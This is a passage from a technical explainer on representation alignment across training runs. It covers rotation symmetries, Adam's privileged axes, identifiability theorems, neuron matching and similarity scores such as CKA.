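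The matrix Q doesn't have to be square. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses rectangular matrices with orthonormal columns to place a narrow stream inside a wider one without changing the transformer's function. McCann lists smaller changes that also preserve the function: reordering attention heads, rotating the space inside each head, and reordering and rescaling the hidden units of a ReLU block.

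### When every orientation is equally likely

Many orientations would work equally well, and the starting weights and the update rule determine which one training reaches.

If the entries of W₁ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the probability of a particular W₁ depends only on the sum of its squared entries. Rotation preserves this sum, so OW₁ is as likely a starting point as W₁. The same holds for W₂ and W₂Oᵀ.

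If we run gradient descent from both starting points, the second network remains a rotated copy of the first throughout training. In the original network, the gradient for W₁ is W₂ᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. The rotated network has the same product and therefore the same G, but its second matrix is W₂Oᵀ, so the gradient for its first matrix is OW₂ᵀG, which is the original gradient rotated. The gradient for the second matrix is rotated in the same way. After one step, the second network is therefore still a rotated copy of the first, and the same argument applies to every later step.

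An update rule with this property is called rotation-equivariant. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove that stochastic gradient descent has this property, provided that both runs use the same batches of data in the same order. Momentum preserves it because rotating the gradients rotates their weighted sum in the same way.

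Stretching a linear network's hidden directions can leave its output unchanged, but stretching before gradient descent gives a different result from stretching after it. Take a network with one hidden unit and weights u and v, whose output is uvx. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. But the gradient for u is proportional to v, so it halves, when it would have to double for the stretched run to keep matching the original. Training therefore partly influences the scale of each hidden direction, but does not influence the orientation of the hidden directions as a whole.

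Suppose we train two networks independently in this way, and let R be the Procrustes rotation from the activations A of one to the activations B of the other. For any rotation Q, training was exactly as likely to produce BQ as B. With BQ in place of B, the best rotation would have been RQ, so R and RQ have the same distribution for every Q. Only the Haar distribution has this property, so R is Haar-random as long as the activations vary in enough directions to determine it.

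This derivation does not depend on how well R fits. Two networks that had learned entirely different things would also have a Haar-random R between them if their training met the same conditions. Evidence that fitted rotations look Haar-random, such as McCann's, therefore supports the claim that training favours no orientation, but does not show whether the runs learned the same features.

### Adam and other sources of preferred axes

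In practice, training departs from these conditions in several ways, and each departure leaves a smaller set of rotations equally likely. Most often, the remaining set consists of signed permutations, which relabel the axes and may reverse some of them.

| Departure | Rotations that remain equally likely |
|---|---|
| Adam instead of gradient descent | Signed permutations |
| Starting weights drawn uniformly from an interval | Signed permutations |
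| A separate learned gain for each coordinate | Signed permutations |
| LayerNorm's mean subtraction | Those that keep the all-ones axis in place |
| Embedding or output weights shared between runs | Those that keep in place every direction these weights write to or read from |

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, s, and moves the weight in proportion to m/(√s + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. On the first step this is almost exactly the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of (3, 1) for two weights gives a step of (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (1.4, 2.8), but Adam's step is still (1, 1). To match the first run, it would have to be the original step rotated by the same 45 degrees, which is (0, 1.4).

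*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that only signed permutations avoid this problem. The proof uses a gradient of length 1 along a single axis, which a rotation turns into a vector u of length 1. Adam's first step on u has entries uⱼ/(|uⱼ| + ε), whereas rotating its first step on the original gradient gives entries uⱼ/(1 + ε). The two agree only if every nonzero entry of u is 1 or −1, and because u has length 1, it can have only one such entry. The rotation must therefore map every axis to an axis, possibly reversed, which makes it a signed permutation.

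Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, classifies gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared scale as rotation-equivariant, and Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor as not. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function but with rotated coordinates inside each attention head. Under gradient descent, the two models in a pair were indistinguishable. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as pairs that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, which determine what each head attends to, differed by 56%. The starting coordinates can therefore affect the function that Adam learns, as well as how the network represents it.

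The choice of axes also affects how fast Adam learns. Maes and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated weight spaces and found that training slowed by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for an image transformer. These rotations mixed all the weights in the model, which a rotation of the residual stream doesn't do. It mixes the weights entering each unit that reads from the stream, and the weights leaving each unit that writes to it. In the experiments, rotations of incoming weights did no harm, and rotations of outgoing weights did less than the full ones. The residual stream could therefore be closer to the ideal case than the headline figures suggest. (Whether its axes acquire special meanings under Adam is a matter for the next section.)

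Gains break the symmetry during training, even though we can fold them into the weights afterwards. Suppose all gains start at 1, and let G now be the gradient with respect to the input matrix W. The gradients for the gains are the diagonal entries of GWᵀ. Rotating the stream changes this matrix to QᵀGWᵀQ, which generally has a different diagonal. Each gain's update therefore depends on its particular axis, and a rotated network would receive different updates.

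Separate runs still end up in different coordinates without the full symmetry, because randomly relabelling and reversing the axes is enough to scramble them. It is also enough to reproduce one of McCann's checks, the distance of R from the identity. If every signed permutation is equally likely, each diagonal entry of R is as likely to be positive as negative, so the trace of R averages zero. Its variance is 1, because each row of R has length 1 and relabelling makes any of its entries equally likely to land on the diagonal. The expected distance is therefore about √(2d), just as for a Haar-random rotation. McCann trained the small model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the derivation of a Haar-random R doesn't strictly apply there, and we can't tell from the distance whether R is Haar-random anyway.

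Shared weights do affect the distance. In McCann's small models with shared input and output weights, the distance corresponds to a trace of about 7 to 20, too high for a random rotation. A trace in that range would result if 7 to 20 of the 64 directions stayed in place and the rest were random. The models with no shared weights reach a trace of 5.7 at one site, which is also too high for chance. This may be because of their six-dimensional position code, which McCann set by formula and didn't train. If the code occupies the same coordinates in every run, it keeps about six directions in place.

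### What must agree at the last layer

Symmetries allow two networks that compute the same function to differ internally, and identifiability theorems establish limits on those differences. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves such a theorem for the final representation of most classifiers and language models.

In these models, the probability of label y for input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final representation, with M dimensions, and g(y) is the output weight vector for y. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Then the ratio between the probabilities of any two labels a and b is also the same, and taking its logarithm gives

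(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Suppose we choose M pairs of labels and put their difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible, then f(x) = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀf′(x). This matrix doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map takes f′(x) to f(x) for every input. If L′ is also invertible, so is the map.

The requirement that such pairs exist is called the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has more than enough, since its labels are about 50,000 tokens. A classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 units fails the condition because it has at most nine independent differences, so identical outputs would constrain at most nine of the 512 dimensions.

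The two networks don't need the same architecture, since the proof uses only their final representations and outputs. But the proof allows those representations to differ by any invertible linear map, including the stretch in run C. So even if two language models make identical predictions, a rotation might not be enough to map one model's last layer onto the other's.

### Models that only nearly agree

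Separately trained models never have exactly the same output probabilities, and the theorem's conclusion can fail when the probabilities are only close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence while their final representations remain far from linearly related.

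To build such a pair, they start with a model whose output vectors g(y) all have the same length ρ but point in different directions. Each input's representation f(x) lies closest to the vector of its predicted label. They then shuffle the directions among the labels and move each representation along with its label. When ρ is large, both models give the predicted label a probability near 1, and the KL divergence between them is tiny because the probabilities of the other labels hardly affect it. But the clusters of representations now have different neighbours, and in general no linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second. The researchers also found classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that performed equally well but had dissimilar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

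Measuring closeness by the distance between logits instead guarantees a minimum similarity between two models' representations. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model turns into probabilities. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) centre each model's logits and take the root-mean-square distance d between them. They compare the final representations by their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the two are linear functions of each other. This correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where μ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of their M principal directions. The guarantee is weak if the logits barely vary along one of these directions.

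KL divergence also limits d if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some τ, but the limit is too loose to be useful. In that case, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by a constant for a given data distribution. A low loss on the same data therefore gives no practical assurance that two language models' last layers are linearly related.

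The researchers also compared ways of training a student network to imitate a teacher. On a synthetic task with seven labels, every student reached 99.9% accuracy, but students trained on KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.58 with their teachers, against 0.999 for students trained on logits. On bird images, the KL students also lost nearly all the visual attributes that a linear probe could read from the teacher, and scored barely above chance. However, the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence on both datasets, so some of their advantage may come from more successful training rather than from the choice of logits over KL divergence.

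Real language models show partial agreement. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, aligned two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M. As a share of the diameter of the representation space, the average error was 0.219 after the best permutation of the axes, 0.150 after the best rotation with rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. They describe the linear alignment as excellent, which seems generous because its error is only 40% lower than the permutation's. Rotation with rescaling accounts for most of that reduction.

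### Why the middle layers escape

Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on the logits being linear in the final representation. A middle layer is followed by more nonlinear layers, which could undo much more than a linear change. Suppose the early layers of one network produce h and those of another produce φ(h), where φ is nonlinear and invertible. If the second network's later layers reverse φ and then compute the same function as the first network's, the outputs are identical, but no linear map relates the two middle layers. A real network might not be able to learn such a φ or its inverse, but identical outputs don't rule it out.

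A theorem about middle layers therefore has to restrict what the later layers can do. Nelson and colleagues limit how much the later layers distort small distances. If two networks' outputs agree and their later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then a rotation and a shift map one network's middle layer onto the other's, with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). When L is 0, the match is exact. But the bound grows quickly, reaching 0.14 times the constant at 1% distortion and 0.46 times the constant at 10%.

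The researchers tested the prediction on pairs of MNIST autoencoders with three-layer decoders. They adjusted the nonlinearity from ReLU towards a straight line, which reduced how much the decoder distorts distances. As the distortion fell, the two runs' codes came closer to being rotations of each other.

The theorem suits autoencoders because a decoder has to keep different inputs apart. A classifier should give nearly the same output for very different photographs of a dog, so its later layers have to shrink some distances drastically. The same applies to a language model when many different texts call for the same next word. Nelson and colleagues suggest that common regularisation techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. Theory therefore gives a good reason to expect arbitrary orientations in the middle layers of a language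 model, but only measurement can show whether a rotation is enough to align them.

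## Do individual neurons or axes match across runs?

Individual axes match across training runs slightly better than chance, but far too loosely for most findings about a single axis to apply to another run. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one run has no reason to resemble unit 7 in another. Researchers dispute whether unit 7 in one run has a counterpart anywhere in the other.

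*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes two opposing hypotheses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, separate runs arrive at similar geometry but orient it at random, so a unit in one run has no particular counterpart in another. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the same units recur, and two runs differ by little more than a permutation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) defends a position in between for language models, arguing that the axes recur to some degree but that most of what two models share lies along other directions.

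### Special in one network, or the same in several

A basis is privileged if its axes carry more meaning than random directions in the same network. It is convergent if its axes recur, up to relabelling, in separately trained networks. A basis can be privileged without being convergent, though discussions of neurons often merge the two. Suppose one run has a unit for cats and cars and another for dogs and boats, while a second run has a unit for cats and boats and another for dogs and cars. If a nonlinearity acts on each unit, rotating either layer would damage it, so the basis is privileged in both runs. But no unit in one run responds to the same pair of things as a unit in the other.

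In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested image classifiers for both properties and got different answers. The first test used a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn.

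Retraining could not undo the rotations. Accuracy dropped significantly, and the damage grew with depth. The error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights, so the choice of axes matters a great deal in these networks. The experiment by Godfrey and colleagues on a five-layer classifier supports the same conclusion, but the comparison with random weights here also shows how much the rotation destroys.

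For the second test, Brown and colleagues compared networks that started from different random weights. In each layer they searched for the permutation p that maximises the total covariance between unit i of one network and unit p(i) of the other. They call the result the permutation correlation, and it would be close to 1 if the two networks were copies with their units reordered. It hardly changed and stayed well short of 1 as they widened a ResNet-20 classifier by up to 32 times, even though greater width should make the runs more alike. In an infinitely wide network, the randomness of the starting weights averages out and two runs must agree.

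Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones. Brown and colleagues count this as evidence against convergence, but it may have another explanation. Units with random weights probably respond mostly to simple properties of an image, such as its brightness, and two units that both follow brightness will correlate even if they differ in other ways. Training makes units more selective, which removes some of this correlation. A raw correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well arbitrary axes of the same representation would have scored.

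### Rotation as a control

Khosla and Williams match the units of two networks, record the average correlation, then rotate one network's activations and match again. Rotation preserves every distance between the activations for different inputs, so any change in the correlation must come from the axes.

In runs A and B from the four-input example, each unit of B correlates perfectly with a unit of A if we ignore signs, so the average correlation is 1. If we rotate A by 45 degrees, both of its axes mix the two features. The best correlation falls to 0.89 for B's feature-one unit and 0.45 for its feature-two unit, an average of 0.67. Even badly chosen axes can score fairly well, so we need the drop from 1 to 0.67 to tell that A's original axes had counterparts in B.

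A permutation can only match networks with equal numbers of units, so networks of different widths need another method. Pairing each unit with its best match inflates the scores of wide networks. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains all the units of both. Under best-match pairing, each small network matches the large one perfectly, while the small ones score 0 with each other. Their method, soft matching, divides each unit's weight among several partners. If the networks have N and N′ units, the weights Pᵢⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1/N for each unit of the first network and 1/N′ for each unit of the second. The score is the largest possible value of Σ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ under these constraints, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and unit j. In the example, each small network scores 0.5 with the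 large one.

Khosla and Williams applied the method to convolutional networks with different random seeds, architectures (ResNet-20 and VGG-16), and training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). In each comparison, the native axes scored higher than randomly rotated ones in both early and late layers, and the score declined gradually as the rotation increased. They conclude that the networks converge on similar but not identical bases.

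This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' findings, because the two groups compared their scores with different standards. The neurons of separate image classifiers match better than random directions do, but much less well than those of relabelled copies would.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that the privileged axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to the cells that read them, which could explain why systems with no common history might settle on similar axes.

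### Merging two sets of weights

A bolder version of the convergent position concerns weights instead of activations. In *Git Re-Basin* (2023), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa proposed that separately trained networks differ mostly in the order of their hidden units. If so, we could reorder one network's units to match the other's, average the two sets of weights and get a network that still works. Averaging without reordering should fail. If unit 1 detects cats and unit 2 detects dogs in one network, and the reverse is true in the other, both averaged units will detect a blend of cats and dogs.

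One of their methods, weight matching, uses only the weights. In the simplest case, each network has one hidden layer, and the weight matrices are W₁ and W₂ in the first network and V₁ and V₂ in the second. Reordering the second network's hidden units by a permutation matrix P turns V₁ into PV₁ and V₂ into V₂Pᵀ, and the network's output stays the same. Weight matching chooses the P that brings these matrices closest to W₁ and W₂. Because a permutation doesn't change a matrix's norm, this is the same as maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights, an assignment problem that standard algorithms solve quickly. In a deeper network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until reordering any one of them no longer improves the match.

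The usual test of success is linear mode connectivity. Researchers follow the straight line (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ from one network's weights θ₁ to the other's θ₂ and measure the barrier, which is how far the loss or error rises along the way. Two networks are linearly mode connected if there is no barrier between them. Brown and colleagues, summarising results from Ainsworth's group and others, report that permutation brings the error barrier on CIFAR-10 below 2 percentage points in sufficiently wide networks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier shrinks with width but remains quite large.

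Matching neurons would produce a low barrier, but a low barrier can also arise without them. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the barrier fell as the networks grew wider while the permutation correlation stayed flat, so better-matched neurons can't have been the cause. Brown and colleagues then averaged networks without reordering them, and this barrier also fell with width (in every case they recomputed the network's normalisation statistics after averaging). They also averaged a trained network with an untrained one with weights of the same overall size. The loss of accuracy again shrank with width, even though an untrained network has no learned neurons to match.

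They infer that wide networks tolerate noise, and that one network's weights act largely as noise to the other. A rough calculation shows why width would help. When n units contribute to a sum, the total from contributions that agree grows in proportion to n, whereas unrelated contributions partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √n. A layer with 16 times as many units would then have a signal four times as strong relative to the noise.

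Transformers are harder to match because any reordering of the residual stream must be the same in every block. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* obtained low or zero barriers between separately trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers, by allowing rotations of the stream as well as permutations. If the stream's axes matched after relabelling, permutations should have been enough. The warning about noise also applies here, since a low barrier in a merged transformer does not prove that the original models had matching parts.

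### Outlier axes in the residual stream

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times as large as any other, even though the stream's rotation symmetry implies that its axes shouldn't be special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the reason in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of width 1,280, they found 20 to 60 coordinates per layer that exceeded their outlier threshold at some point.

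The researchers measured how privileged the axes are by the kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. If features lie along random directions, the coordinates should look like Gaussian draws, which have a kurtosis of 3. Outliers raise it steeply. A vector with 1,279 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 20 has a kurtosis of about 73. A random rotation would spread the large value over all the coordinates, at around 0.56 each, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3. The real model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated them.

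Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a normalisation that treats all directions alike left the outliers in place. They also ruled out limited numerical precision, because rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. In their most informative experiment, they trained models with a fixed random rotation wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. When all blocks used the same rotation, the outliers vanished from the stream and reappeared in the coordinates the blocks work in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes in its stream. These axes seem to be a side effect of training, and the researchers' remaining candidate for the cause was Adam, which scales each weight's update separately.

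Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this suspicion in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, which doesn't favor any particular axes. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent, it stayed near 0 throughout, even though that run took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The difference is hard to attribute to anything but Adam, though one small model can't establish that Adam is the only cause in large ones.

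Adam can therefore make the stream's axes privileged, but that doesn't make them match across runs. Adam applies the same rule to every axis, so it doesn't determine which features align with an axis or which axis each one aligns with. High kurtosis shows only that some coordinates are unusually large, not that an axis has an interpretable meaning. Testing whether axes match across models requires a different measurement.

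### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran such a test on 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers and three belong to the Mamba family, which uses a different architecture. The researchers gave each model 627 English sentences and averaged its residual-stream activations over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token, and any final token that was punctuation or a special symbol, because the huge activations of these tokens inflated the results.

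The score works much like the one in the four-input example. For each unit in a target model, the researchers find the source axis that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on 60% of the sentences. They then measure that pair's correlation on held-out sentences and average over all target units. They do this for the source model's native axes, randomly rotated axes, and the best rotation they could find by gradient descent.

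They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average score was 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 for random ones. The average difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia seeds had the highest native score, at 0.30, but rotating the axes lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. So sharing an architecture and training data made the models more alike overall but gave their axes no obvious extra agreement.

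The best rotation scored far higher than the native axes in every model. The models therefore share a good deal of structure that their native axes don't line up with, which is evidence against full convergence.

De Varda and colleagues also replaced the target model with human brain activity and with linguistic properties. The brain data came from people reading the same sentences in a scanner. The correlations with brain activity were small throughout. Native axes scored 0.065 and random ones 0.054 in one experiment, and 0.071 and 0.052 in another. The linguistic properties included grammaticality, correct endings on invented words, and ratings of how words relate to the senses and emotions. Across five sets of these, native axes had an average advantage of 0.018 to 0.054, while the best rotations scored between 0.59 and 0.78.

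Those high optimal scores are not very surprising. For a single property, the best rotation only has to turn one axis onto the direction that a linear probe would find. In the study, one rotation served all 16 linguistic tasks about as well as separate rotations did, but the tasks involve only 23 properties, and even the narrowest model has 768 axes to align with them. The comparison between models is more demanding because every unit of the target model needs a good match.

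The advantage of native axes mostly develops during training. The researchers followed pairs of Pythia seeds through 29 checkpoints at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average advantage was 0.003 at the random starting weights, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 by the end, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across sizes. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000, and the advantage was still growing when training stopped. In the larger models, the native score peaked early, around steps 500 to 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered, so the axes' advantage isn't simply a by-product of the models becoming more alike.

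Adam favours no particular assignment of features to axes, so it cannot by itself explain why the same axes recur in the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the neurons in the transformer's MLP blocks, which apply a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, also play a role. According to theoretical work they cite, such units can converge across networks. Because Adam adjusts each neuron's output weights separately, a stream axis could come to receive most of its input from a few neurons and respond to the same features they do. De Varda and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation.

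The gap may also come from fewer axes than it appears to, because the score lets any number of target units match the same source unit. Suppose one source axis alone carries a strong signal that both models track, such as sentence length. Many target units will correlate with that axis. Rotating the source mixes the signal with others and lowers all those correlations, even if no other axis has a counterpart. Outlier axes make this a realistic concern. Soft matching, which limits how often a unit can be matched, would help show whether many axes or only a few produce the gap.

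De Varda and colleagues report that native axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks than in language models. They suggest that language forces a model to reuse the same units for many purposes. The difference could also come from where researchers measured, since convolutional networks apply a nonlinearity to each unit and the residual stream has none.

### How a near-random rotation leaves room for a small gap

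McCann found that the rotations between Pythia-70m seeds were indistinguishable from random ones. This result and the axis convergence that de Varda and colleagues measured can both hold, because the convergence is small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of a unit's variance, and 0.25 to about 6%, so even the best match leaves over nine-tenths of the variance unexplained. A rotation that spreads nearly all of each axis over hundreds of others will look random in most respects, even if it puts slightly more weight on one of them than a random rotation would.

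Two of McCann's checks, the distance from the identity and the eigenvalue test, couldn't have detected the effect, because even a perfect match between relabelled axes can pass both.

The search for the nearest permutation is more relevant. In a space with d axes, the squared distance between a rotation and a permutation is 2d(1 − c), where c is the average cosine between matched axes. McCann's distance of 29.6 in 512 dimensions gives a c of 0.14, roughly what chance alone produces when each axis has 512 possible matches. If real agreement between the axes added 0.01 to 0.02 to c, in line with the gaps for Pythia, the distance would drop to about 29.3 or 29.4. This conversion is rough because correlations equal cosines only when activations vary equally in all directions. Detecting such a small drop would require knowing the random value very precisely and fitting the rotation only where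 the activations determine it.

When reusing a probe or a steering vector in a separately trained model, it is better to assume that the two models' residual streams differ by a random rotation than by a relabelling of their axes. Relabelling the axes would recover very little of a direction, while a fitted rotation can recover much of it.

### Neurons inside the blocks

MLP neurons are better candidates for matching than the residual stream's axes, because their nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis by construction. Researchers have argued in several recent studies that these neurons are also good units for understanding a model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so researchers can trace a model's computations without training an SAE.

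Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that researchers misread the evidence for the common view that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts together more or less arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to the architecture of early image models and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture of one such model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. For language models, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, according to the summary by inneratom-ai (2026) in the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.

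The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Its sparsity figures come from one model, but inneratom-ai measured 23 others and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold.

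In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in different contexts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so the layers of one model largely share a coordinate system.

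None of these findings shows that neurons recur across separate training runs. Cammarata's central claim is about how interpretable neurons are within a network, and Shone and Dunlap's tests concern neurons and layers within single models. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) does compare models, but it compares fine-tuned models with the base model they came from, so each pair starts from the same learned weights. Two networks could both have perfectly interpretable neurons and still split the computation among those neurons differently.

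Cammarata's argument bears on convergence indirectly. If networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, two runs should group them differently, as in the example of cats, cars, dogs and boats, whereas groupings that follow from the data should tend to reappear after retraining. Separately trained copies of GPT-2 allow a direct test, and only a small minority of their neurons have close counterparts in the other copies.

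## What do similarity scores such as CKA say about coordinates?

A score such as CKA gives almost no information about whether two networks share a coordinate system, because it is designed to ignore coordinates. It measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each network, then compares those similarities between networks. Rotating the activations doesn't change them, so two training runs can get a perfect score even though a probe trained on one fails completely on the other. A low score doesn't rule out a simple fitted map that relates the two runs exactly.

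### How the scores work

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs, with every column centred. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the bars denote Frobenius norms. The matrix XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in these tables, so CKA is the cosine between the two tables when we write each as one long list. If we rotate the first network's activations by R, the table becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which is XXᵀ again.

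Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a pair of directions, one in each space, along which the inputs' positions correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the usual score is the average of these correlations. Each direction counts equally, even if the activations barely vary along it, so stretching either space doesn't change the score. SVCCA applies CCA after reducing each network's activations to the top principal components that explain a set share of the variance, often 99%.

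Procrustes distance is the mismatch ‖XR − Y‖ that remains after fitting the best rotation R. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the order of distances between inputs. For each input, we list its k nearest inputs in each network and find the fraction of the k that appear on both lists, then average this fraction over all inputs.

The table shows which changes to one network's activations leave each score the same, and the scores for the runs in the four-input example. Permutations are a special case of rotations, so they don't change any of these scores either.

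| Score | Rotation | Rescaling all axes equally | Any invertible linear map | Runs A and B | Runs A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change | 1 | 0.62 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Same | Same | Same | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | Same | Same | Same if it keeps the same subspace | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | Same | Changes | Can change | 0 | 2.8 |
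| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2 | Same | Same | Can change | 1 | 0.75 |

Every score rates runs A and B as a perfect match, even though A's probe for feature one fails in B.

The scores for A and C disagree because of the stretch. In A, the dot products are 4 and −4 within the pair of inputs 1 and 2, and 1 and −1 within the pair 3 and 4. In C, the second pair's values grow to 9 and −9. The cosine between the two tables of dot products is 100/√(68 × 388), or 0.62. But an affine map relates A and C exactly, and it transfers every probe and steering vector without loss, given the right rule for each.

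The scores also depend on the settings. If SVCCA kept only 65% of the variance, it would keep feature one in A and feature two in C, and its score would fall from 1 to 0. Nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.75 because inputs 3 and 4 are among each other's two nearest neighbours in A but not in C. Many researchers first scale every activation vector to length 1, which would undo the stretch in this example and raise the overlap to 1.

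Testing whether two runs share axes requires a score that changes under rotation, such as soft matching from the previous section.

### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues popularized CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They wanted a score that ignores rotations, partly because gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights is as likely to produce a rotated network as the original. They didn't want it to ignore stretches, because they considered scale part of what a network has learned. Their reasons were that gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance, and that separate runs tend to have similar high-variance directions.

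"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the paper used the scores to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Guessing would pick the right layer about one time in ten.

| Score | Matching layer found |
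|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| CCA, better of two versions | 10.6% |

This result was important because earlier work had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common. The contrast was much weaker for transformers, where all the scores did better than chance and CCA was among the best. The test checks whether a score can match layers by depth, not whether the networks share coordinates. CKA can find the matching layer if the similarities between inputs change from layer to layer in the same way in both networks. The result would have been the same even if all ten networks had unrelated axes at every layer.

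### Directions with little variance

We can also write CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances along the components of the two networks, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the inputs' positions along those components, scaled to length 1. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²).

CKA weights each overlap (uᵢ·vⱼ)² by λᵢμⱼ, so a feature with ten times the variance of another in both networks counts a hundred times as much. One version of CCA adds up the same overlaps without these weights.

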